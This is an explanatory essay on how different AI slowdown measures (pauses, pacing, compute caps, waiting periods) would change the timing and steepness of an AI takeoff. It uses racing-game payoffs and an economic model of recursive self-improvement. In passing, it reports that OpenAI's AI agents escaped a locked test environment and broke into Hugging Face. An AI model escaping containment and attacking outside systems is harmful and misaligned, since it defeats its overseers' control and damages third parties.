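# How slowing AI development could change the shape of an AI takeoff

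## Takeoff and the ways a slowdown can alter it

An AI takeoff is the period that begins when AI systems largely automate AI research and ends when they far exceed human experts at nearly all cognitive work. This period matters because once AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, each improvement can speed up the next. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it comes in degrees, from a programmer who relies on a coding assistant to a system that designs its successor with no human help. Nobody knows how strong the loop will be, and forecasts of the length of takeoff range from a few months to many years.

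A slowdown intervention is any rule, agreement or voluntary act meant to slow the advance of frontier AI, which means the most capable systems in existence, including those that companies have not released. The effect of an intervention depends on when the delay comes as well as how long it lasts, though public argument is mostly about the length. Two interventions could each delay the end of takeoff by a year and still produce very different takeoffs, because one adds the year while AI is a helpful tool and the other adds it while AI systems are running most of the research.

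### The milestones

The usual milestones come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress by simulation. Takeoff starts at roughly the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's programming. A system qualifies if a company of today could replace all its human programmers with it, using 5% of the company's computing power, and still move as fast as it would with those programmers and no AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, the group's set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, uses a looser test, which is whether a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give up AI.

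AI research requires research taste as well as programming skill. Research taste means knowing what to investigate, which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. The Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the coding, so it fully automates AI research. The test is again one of preference, namely whether a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than employ the best human team in the world without any AI.

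Takeoff ends with the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all these jobs at once, because there might not be enough chips. The modellers say their translation from research skill to general ability is very rough, so this milestone is the least precise of the three.

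Takeoff in this sense concerns what AI can do, and its economic effects could come years later. Some writers also use an earlier starting point or a later endpoint, so published figures for the length of takeoff are not always comparable. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's modellers, uses superintelligence as the endpoint, meaning an AI twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. In December 2025 he put the chance of reaching it within a year of the Automated Coder at 30%, and within three years at 60%. The simulation alone gave 26% and 43%, but he raised both figures, partly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

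Until 2026, AI takeoff and ways to slow it were largely subjects for forecasters. In November, METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, mostly because of AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Slowdowns were no longer hypothetical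 either. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts, and Anthropic put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. There were also proposals for longer delays. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. Not everyone accepts the forecasts behind this urgency. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points to internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than those forecasts assume.

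### Four things a slowdown can change

The shape of a takeoff has four parts: the date it begins, how long it lasts, its top speed, and how much time passes at each level of capability. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose that without a slowdown, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2028 and takeoff lasts 18 months, a length the AI Futures Project also uses for illustration. Suppose also that capability is measured in points, with the Superhuman AI Researcher 12 points above the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI another 48 points above that. We can then add 12 months in two different places.

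| | No slowdown | Extra year before Automated Coder | Extra year after Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | July 2028 | July 2029 | July 2028 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | July 2029 | July 2030 | July 2030 |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Fastest progress | 4 points a month | 4 points a month | 2 points a month |
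| AI at hand in the extra time | weaker than an Automated Coder | weaker than an Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher and above |

With either slowdown, the takeoff ends in July 2030. The early slowdown delays the whole takeoff by a year but leaves it just as steep. The late one keeps the same starting date but makes the takeoff longer. Above the Superhuman AI Researcher, each point takes half a month instead of a quarter of a month, and over 48 points the extra time adds up to the 12 months.

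A slowdown can also lengthen takeoff without lowering its top speed. Suppose that in the late schedule the company pauses for a year when it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher, then resumes at the old rate of 4 points a month. Takeoff still lasts 30 months and ends in July 2030, but its fastest stretch is as fast as it would have been without the slowdown. All the extra time falls at a single capability level, so safety researchers get a full year with one kind of system but no extra time with the stronger systems that follow.

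The numbers have two weaknesses. There is no agreed scale for capability, so a claim about the "fastest rate" depends on the scale chosen, whereas dates and lengths depend only on agreeing when each milestone has arrived. The early schedule also assumes that a year's delay would not change the rest of the takeoff, which is disputable. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, suspects that a later takeoff would be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, however, runs in which the Automated Coder arrives early tend to have fast takeoffs.

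By 2023, writers on AI strategy had distinguished delaying powerful AI from gaining time late in its development. They also noticed that these goals can conflict. For example, persuading companies to spend less on computing power today might lead them to raise spending faster later, which would add months now but take some away when AI is strongest.

### What AI research consumes

The path of one idea through an AI company shows where a slowdown could have an effect. A researcher suspects that a change in the training method would help models learn more from the same data. A programmer or an AI writes the code. Chips run the experiment, often in several small versions, and the researcher reads the results and keeps the idea or drops it. The ideas that are kept go into the next large training run, which needs a great many chips for weeks or months. The finished model then helps with the next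 round of ideas, and also needs chips to run.

AI companies use chips in research to run experiments, train new models, and run the AI systems that work as programmers and researchers. Research compute is the computing power used for this work. It doesn't include chips that serve paying customers, though a company can move most of those to research if it chooses.

People are another input. They write code, choose research directions and judge results, and AI takes over the coding before the other two. Methods are also an input, but using them does not use them up. A company that finds a better way to train models keeps that knowledge through any pause, and a competitor may learn it too.

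Research throughput is the amount of useful research that people and AI systems together get done in a month. Its inputs, such as programming labor and chips, can only partly replace one another. If a company has a huge supply of automated programmers but few spare chips, the programmers will have to wait for experiments to finish. For this reason, further gains in coding add less and less to research throughput in the AI Futures Project's simulation.

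### Pauses, pacing, caps and waiting periods

A pause halts improvements to frontier capabilities, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. As Rodriguez stresses, people could keep using their chatbots, since companies could go on selling the models they already have. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies must devote all their computing power to outside customers or leave it idle. Some progress would continue even then. Companies might prepare training data for later use, and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

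Pacing means slowing frontier AI progress without stopping it, usually so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" more broadly, for any control over when AI above a given level gets built, including a pause. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates pacing from pauses, which raise the additional problem of what happens when they end.

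A compute cap is an upper limit on computing power, and its effect depends on which uses it covers. A cap on research compute covers experiments, training and AI workers. A cap on a single training run lets the company use its remaining chips for experiments and AI workers, and so keep looking for methods that get more out of each permitted run. An external-inference minimum limits research compute indirectly, by reserving a share of a company's chips for running finished models ("inference") for outside customers. In the AI Futures Project's example, 70% goes to customers and another 25% to safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

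A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to improve later models. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei proposes one of 60 to 90 days, required by law, as La Nación reports. The AI Futures Project's figure is nine months, long enough that the public would normally have a model before the company's own researchers could use it for their work.

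### Sorting the proposals

These measures can be combined in many ways. The August 2026 proposals come with a classification that divides any slowdown measure into five parts. The table lists the main options for each part, with the 70% external-inference minimum as an example.

| Part | Main options | In the 70% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Target: what the measure acts on | measured capabilities; the division or supply of computing power; estimates of risk; the use of AI in AI research; human researchers; public releases; incentives to do research | division of computing power |
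| Incentive mechanism: how it pushes | percentage or absolute limits; taxes and subsidies; hard lines | percentage minimum |
| Authority: who imposes it | a government; companies themselves; an international agreement | US government |
| Auditor: who checks | independent assessors; a government agency; rival companies; the public; whistleblowers | independent assessors |
| Access: what the auditor can see | public information; answers to set questions; company systems, as an employee sees them; daily work from inside the company; computing power directly | roughly what a privileged employee sees |

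This breakdown shows that Anthropic's 14-day wait and the wait that Amodei wants in law both target the use of new models in research, and differ mainly in length and in who imposes them. Computing power is fairly easy to count, so an auditor can check a compute rule without much argument, but it is only a proxy for danger. A limit on estimated risk addresses the danger directly, but it depends on assessors' judgement, which companies would lobby to soften and a hostile government could use against a firm it disliked. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the cruder rules and would like to end up with a limit on risk.

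### Five channels

A rule's effect on a takeoff is a separate question from its design, and depends on which part of AI companies' work the rule changes. A rule can act through five channels: what companies want, which models they may train and use, how much computing power research gets, how much research gets done, and whether rivals slow down together.

Company incentives come first because they affect how well everything else works. A company that still wants to go as fast as possible will look for gaps in any limit, so some rules try to change the incentives themselves. For example, under a requirement to publish safety research, a company that slipped capabilities work into the 25% set aside for safety research would pay for all the computing power and share the results with all its competitors.

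Rules on permitted training and use work more directly. A regulator might demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a given training run or use of a model is acceptably safe. This can add time at a chosen capability level, but it may add none if the company can make its case immediately. A regulator might also impose a waiting period. It would have the most effect in a fast takeoff, when a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest one, and would hardly matter if AI contributed little to research.

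In the AI Futures Project's modelling, holding research to a constant small share of a company's chips gains most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, whereas the nine-month rule allows faster progress at those levels and slows it more at high ones. These results come from a simulation, and no company has yet tried either rule. Still, they give a reason to expect that how AI development is slowed affects the shape of takeoff as well as the length of the delay.

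Research throughput falls whenever a rule takes away chips or bars researchers from using the best models. It can also fall when a company moves staff off capabilities work, even if its chips and models stay the same. La Nación reports that Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. That leaves fewer people to choose and interpret capabilities experiments on the same machines.

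Coordination largely determines how long the other four can last. When a company pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might make several months' worth of progress in that month, as Rodriguez points out, and the gap would keep widening for as long as the pause lasted. A company that held back alone would then lose the most ground during takeoff itself, which is the period a late slowdown is meant to stretch.

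## What AI companies want and what could change it

Leaders of several AI companies say that AI is advancing too fast, while their companies keep advancing it. They may be sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this situation.

### A racing game

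Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between racing and slowing. The numbers here are invented. Each company starts with 10 points, which stand for everything it cares about, including its own survival. If one company races while the other slows, it takes 6 points from the slower company, because customers, investors and researchers move to whoever has the better model. Each company that races also lowers both companies' scores by 2 points, because racing raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both.

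| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 14 |
| A races | A 14, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

If B slows, A gets 14 points by racing and 10 by slowing. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 2 by slowing. Racing gets A 4 more points in both cases, so A races, and B reasons the same way. Both companies racing is the equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because they end up with 6 points each, though both would prefer the 10 they would each get if both slowed.

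The 4 points are the 6-point prize minus the 2 points of danger that a racing company creates for itself. They don't include the 2 points of danger it creates for its rival, and the table leaves out the danger to everyone else.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the same model to the real industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI. They accept that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

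More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that stopped releasing models while its rivals carried on could therefore lose customers quickly. The figure is much weaker evidence that companies would lose customers in a joint slowdown, since there would be no newer models to switch to. Slowing down also wouldn't cut Anthropic's costs much. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate, and it owes that money however its business does.

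In this game, A would slow down whatever B did if it believed that the added danger from its own racing would lose it more than 6 points. Evidence of danger can therefore change a company's behaviour without any new rule. OpenAI held back some of its training in August, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports, a few weeks after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

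### Changing the payoffs

Governments can't do much about how dangerous AI is in the short run, but they can change what a company gains by racing.

Consider first a rule that leaves customer revenue intact. Suppose a company that slows earns 2 points by using its spare research chips to serve customers. Each company now gets 12 points if both slow, and a company that slows alone gets 4. Racing still earns 14 against a rival that slows and 6 against a rival that races, so both companies still race. But the gain from racing has halved, from 4 points to 2, and extra sales worth more than 4 points would remove it. If a law limits research at both companies, protecting their revenue also gives them less reason to fight the law or look for gaps in it. This is part of the appeal of an external-inference minimum.

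Compulsory publication has a stronger effect. If each company had to publish its capabilities research immediately, in enough detail for rivals to use, it would pay for the work and everyone would get the results. In the extreme case, the 6-point prize disappears. If its rival slows, a company then gets 10 points for slowing and 8 for racing. If its rival races, the company gets 8 for slowing and 6 for racing. Slowing is better in both cases, so both companies slow and neither needs to trust the other. This holds as long as a company that races keeps less than 2 points of the prize.

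In practice a company might keep more than that. Much know-how never gets written down, and a company could profit from a finding while its rivals were still adapting it to their own systems. Publication would also give the results to developers in countries where the rule doesn't apply. The rule discourages research, but the results of any research that companies still do would spread faster.

A risk ceiling changes how companies race. Suppose a safer AI design removes the added danger but lowers the builder's payoff by 3 points. Without a ceiling, no company uses it, because it spares the builder only 2 points of danger and the other 2 points of benefit go to the rival. Now suppose a regulator bars any model whose estimated risk is too high, so only a company with the safer design can go forward. If the rival slows, racing with that design gives a company 13 points and slowing gives it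 10. If the rival races, racing gives it 7 and slowing gives it 4. Both companies still race, but they do it more safely and end up with 7 points each instead of 6. How much time this adds to takeoff depends on how long the safer design takes to build and check. If companies find one quickly, the ceiling might add very little.

The last change is a credible promise to match a rival's choice. Suppose A commits to slowing if B slows and racing if B races. B can no longer race while A slows, so B slows because it gets 10 points if both slow and only 6 if both race.

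| Change | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 2 | 6 | Both race |
| Slowing brings in extra sales | 12 | 14 | 4 | 6 | Both race |
| Companies must publish capabilities research | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | Both slow |
| Risk ceiling, with a safer design available | 10 | 13 | 4 | 7 | Both race, with the safer design |
| Credible promise to match | 10 | ruled out | ruled out | 6 | Both slow |

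A's promise is hard to make credible because A would gain 4 points by breaking it once B has slowed. The promise is easier to believe if the companies choose again every month, can see each other's choices, and would both race permanently after either one cheats. A company that cheats then gains 4 points once but loses 4 points in every later month, so it can't expect to gain overall if the chance that the game continues for another month is always at least 50%.

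Takeoff makes such a promise harder to keep. When AI does most of the research, a month's head start could be worth far more than it is now. If the prize doubles to 12 points, cheating brings 10 extra points in the first month, and the promise holds only if the chance of another month is above about 71%. That chance would probably also fall, because a company that gets far enough ahead no longer has a rival that can retaliate. So a slowdown that rests on promises alone is most likely to hold before or early in takeoff and to break at the highest capability levels, which means it would gain time mostly while AI is still weak.

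### What the companies have done

Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause when its safeguards fell short. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (from the new policy, as quoted by Futurism), and the world could end up less safe.

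Both changes concern what a company may do when its rivals race, but the equilibrium moves only if the company promises what it will do when they slow down. Anthropic came closer to such a promise in June, when it called for a globally coordinated way to pause and pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. This is a real weakness of matching promises among many companies, since a single refusal releases all the others. Two companies can still bind each other this way.

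Amodei went further on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety work.

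His plan has three steps. The first is to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access roughly like an employee's, and this is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, some of which would need government help to be legal. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Evaluators would let a company check whether its rivals are keeping their promises, which it needs to know if its own promise depends on theirs, but they don't slow development themselves.

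Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Business Standard. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and reshared his proposal that competitors examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" and linked it to his plan for an industry standards body, which would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Of the three, only Altman is reported to have made a new commitment, which was to allow inspection.

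Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, as Tech Trenches points out. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the racing game, companies that want a joint slowdown but don't have one would behave in roughly this way.

Anthropic became answerable to public shareholders on 19 November, when it listed its shares and raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at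 the Wharton School, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will pace its research only if the whole industry does (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He also sees recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, since Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. His claim about pacing is a little too strong, because Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. Outside shareholders cannot simply order the company to speed up, because by Mowshowitz's account, a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

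Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei published his second essay on pacing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five elements Amodei wants in a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. By then Anthropic was taking some small steps alone, including the training delay and the 14-day waiting period. For anything larger, it wanted a law that also bound its competitors.

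### The race to the top

Amodei justifies building frontier AI, despite the dangers he describes, with an argument he calls the "race to the top". He sets it out again in the November essay.

Amodei begins by claiming that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, what safeguards they add, and how societies govern them. Mowshowitz accepts much of this for today's systems, but he objects that Amodei gives no reason to think careful work will also be enough for far stronger AI. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.

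Amodei's next premise is that many developers can build powerful AI, so it would arrive even if Anthropic stayed out. He adds that a careful company can succeed commercially and so remain important enough for others to notice. Anthropic's record supports this. Founded only in 2021, it has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

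The argument then depends on whether rivals copy good practices. Amodei says they do, partly because companies can adopt safety techniques that others publish and partly because they compete for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If all this is right, Anthropic's existence lowers the risk from other companies' models as well as its own.

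The promise to admit evaluators is a good test, and OpenAI copied it within days. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, since both have trade secrets to protect. Copying also seems easiest when a company gives up little by doing it. A company that lets in an evaluator loses some secrecy and convenience, whereas one that slows down alone loses customers. Amodei doesn't claim that a good example will be enough, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

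Amodei also concedes the main objection, that a leading company has the most influence on its rivals but speeds up the whole field by leading. Mowshowitz argues more harshly that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, which draws its rivals into both races, and he considers its "top" woefully inadequate anyway. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the example would have less force. He answers the main objection by saying that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly, but has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

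Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. On these rough numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. If we also assume that Anthropic has an even chance of building powerful AI first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it.

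But those figures hold only if Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If its presence sped up the race enough to lower the chance by 15 percentage points whoever won, the chance would fall to 55%, and the world would be better off with Anthropic out of the race. The break-even reduction is 10 points, or 5 if Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. Anthropic's influence on rivals favors staying in, because it would raise the 60%. Nobody has measured either effect. The revenue Anthropic has given up is evidence of its intentions, but not of how much its presence has sped up OpenAI and Google.

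### Do the incumbents gain from regulation?

Some critics think the companies want rules because rules would protect them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this charge the day Amodei's second essay came out. He argued that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out.

But a selfish company that fears a disaster would ask for a law even if there were no newcomers. In the racing game, a law that makes both companies slow down raises each one's score from 6 points to 10.

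There are still good reasons for suspicion. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, and the best freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic would benefit commercially if audits and waiting periods also burdened the developers of those cheaper models. The September essay also came at a convenient time. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had a rough third quarter, struggling against OpenAI, and a company that has fallen behind has less to lose from a general slowdown.

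The physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark says AI companies stalled regulation in the years before that and so helped create the race they now give as their excuse, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Amodei says Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips, and data on AI's effects on jobs. He says these weren't enough but were all that had seemed possible.

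Amodei's current proposals don't look much like a bid for protection. He wants a federal law that serves mainly as a minimum, leaves states free to go further in most areas, and keeps companies liable for harm even when they comply with the law. An incumbent seeking protection would probably want one federal law that overrode the states and shielded companies from lawsuits. Legal costs are also unlikely to be what keeps newcomers from the frontier, given that Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

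The best evidence of sacrifice comes from a time when Anthropic was ahead. Claude Mythos could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld it from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That is his own estimate, but a company that only wanted to protect its position would have had little reason to wait.

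Other apparent sacrifices are harder to measure. After Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning news of its training delay came out, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders never saw the original training schedule, so they can't check how long the delay was. It still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

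Le Pogam also objects that, whatever anyone's motives, Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Whether a law would shut out competitors depends largely on which companies it defines as frontier developers. If it covered only the few leading companies, a firm like Argil would be unaffected and the followers would have a chance to catch up. If it also covered developers whose models are a few months behind, they would have the same duties with far less money to meet them.

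## How research effort turns into faster AI progress

A slowdown takes inputs away from AI research, such as chips, people or the newest models. How much this delays the next model depends on how the inputs work together and on how much each improvement in AI helps researchers find the next one. Economists have studied the same question in industries from farming to semiconductors, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI.

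### A formula for research

They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls. If a company finds methods that let it train an equally good model on half as many chips, its efficiency has doubled. A simplified version of their model is:

*g* = *k* × *R*ᵖ ÷ *A*ᵈ

Here *g* is the growth rate of efficiency, *A* is the current level of efficiency, and *R* is research effort, which combines all the inputs. The exponent *p* measures how strongly extra effort raises the growth rate. If *p* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If *p* is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *d* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *d* is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The constant *k*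 sets the units.

Research effort depends on the computing power available for experiments, *E*, and on labor, *N*. People and AI systems both supply labor:

*N* = *H* + *q* × *K*

*H* is the number of human researchers, *K* is the number of AI workers the company has chips to run, and *q* is how much research one AI worker does compared with one person. A model's capability depends on efficiency multiplied by *T*, the computing power used to train it. More capable models have a higher *q*, so better methods lead to more research labor, which leads to still better methods.

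| Term | Measures that change it |
|---|---|
| *H*, human researchers | moving engineers to safety work |
| *K*, AI workers | barring AI from research; limits on research compute |
| *q*, quality of AI workers | waiting periods, which keep researchers on older models |
| *E*, computing power for experiments | limits on research compute |
| *T*, computing power of a training run | caps on single runs; a required safety case |
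| *A*, efficiency reached so far | publication or secrecy, which affect how much each company learns from the others |

Incentives affect how much of each input a company uses, and coordination determines how many companies a measure covers. No rule can change *p* or *d* much, because they depend on how hard the science is.

### When progress speeds itself up

Each gain in efficiency makes AI workers better and the next idea harder to find. Progress speeds itself up if the first effect outweighs the second. Let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1% and the company adds no people or chips. The condition is then:

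*p* × *s* > *d*

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration. If *p* and *d* are both 1, research effort has to more than double each time efficiency doubles. The table shows three invented cases in which the first doubling takes 8 months. The simplifying assumption is that research effort rises only when a doubling is complete.

| Research effort after each doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
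|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises by half | 8 months | 10.7 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 51.9 |
| doubles | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| rises 2.5 times | 8 months | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 23.6 |

In the top row, AI has more than tripled research effort by the start of the fourth doubling, but progress is still slower than it was at the beginning. So AI can be very useful to researchers without setting off a runaway process. Real companies also keep hiring people and buying chips, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more of both, so progress can stay fast even when AI's help with research wouldn't be enough to sustain it.

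The condition also distinguishes slowdowns that only lengthen takeoff from those that stop it accelerating. Suppose some obstacle makes every doubling in the bottom row take 50% longer. The four doublings then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, or about 35 months in all, but each is still shorter than the last. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes this argument about a shortage of good training data, and it applies equally to a rule that cuts every company's research effort by a fixed fraction. To stop the acceleration, a rule has to weaken the link between better models and more research, for example by barring researchers from using the newest models.

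### When chips hold back the workers

Adding AI workers increases research effort more when their labor can easily replace computing power for experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. In the next table, labor, experimental computing power and research effort all start at one unit, then labor increases while computing power stays the same.

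| How well labor replaces chips (elasticity) | Formula for *R* | Effort with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | Loss if a rule then removes 90% of the labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | the smaller of *E* and *N* | 1 | 1 | none |
| Poorly (0.5) | 2 ÷ (1/*E* + 1/*N*) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8% |
| Moderately (1) | √(*E* × *N*) | 3.2 | 10 | 68% |
| Well (2) | ((√*E* + √*N*) ÷ 2)² | 4.3 | 30 | 86% |

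If labor is a poor substitute for the chips used in experiments, research effort can never more than double, however many AI workers a company has. An acceleration could start and then fade, because *s* falls towards zero as labor becomes plentiful. Barring AI from research would then have little effect, while taking away chips for experiments would slow research a great deal.

A lot depends on the elasticity, and nobody knows what it is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The best test would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. Because that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers on how much more progress they would make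 with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Some kinds of labor can hold back others too. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, concludes that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output there. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old. A commenter on Kwa's analysis argues that if other work had taken half of researchers' time and was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only let them do twice as much of that work, so they could use only twice as much code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that the bottleneck is looser than that, or that much of the extra code isn't worth much. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own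 code*.

### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also estimate that *p* and *d* are about equal, because efficiency, the number of researchers and the number of chips for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. So acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%, since 4.5 such increases would nearly double it.

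The actual rise was probably smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and between the two releases Anthropic's engineers began to report that Claude made them four times as productive. The economists think that figure is too high, but even if it were right, productivity would have risen by 9% per point, which is close to the top row of the table of doublings.

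I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 9% and the 15% threshold. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was rising. The 15% assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year, but one estimate the economists cite is tenfold. Changing only that assumption lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the same evidence then puts the loop above it. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

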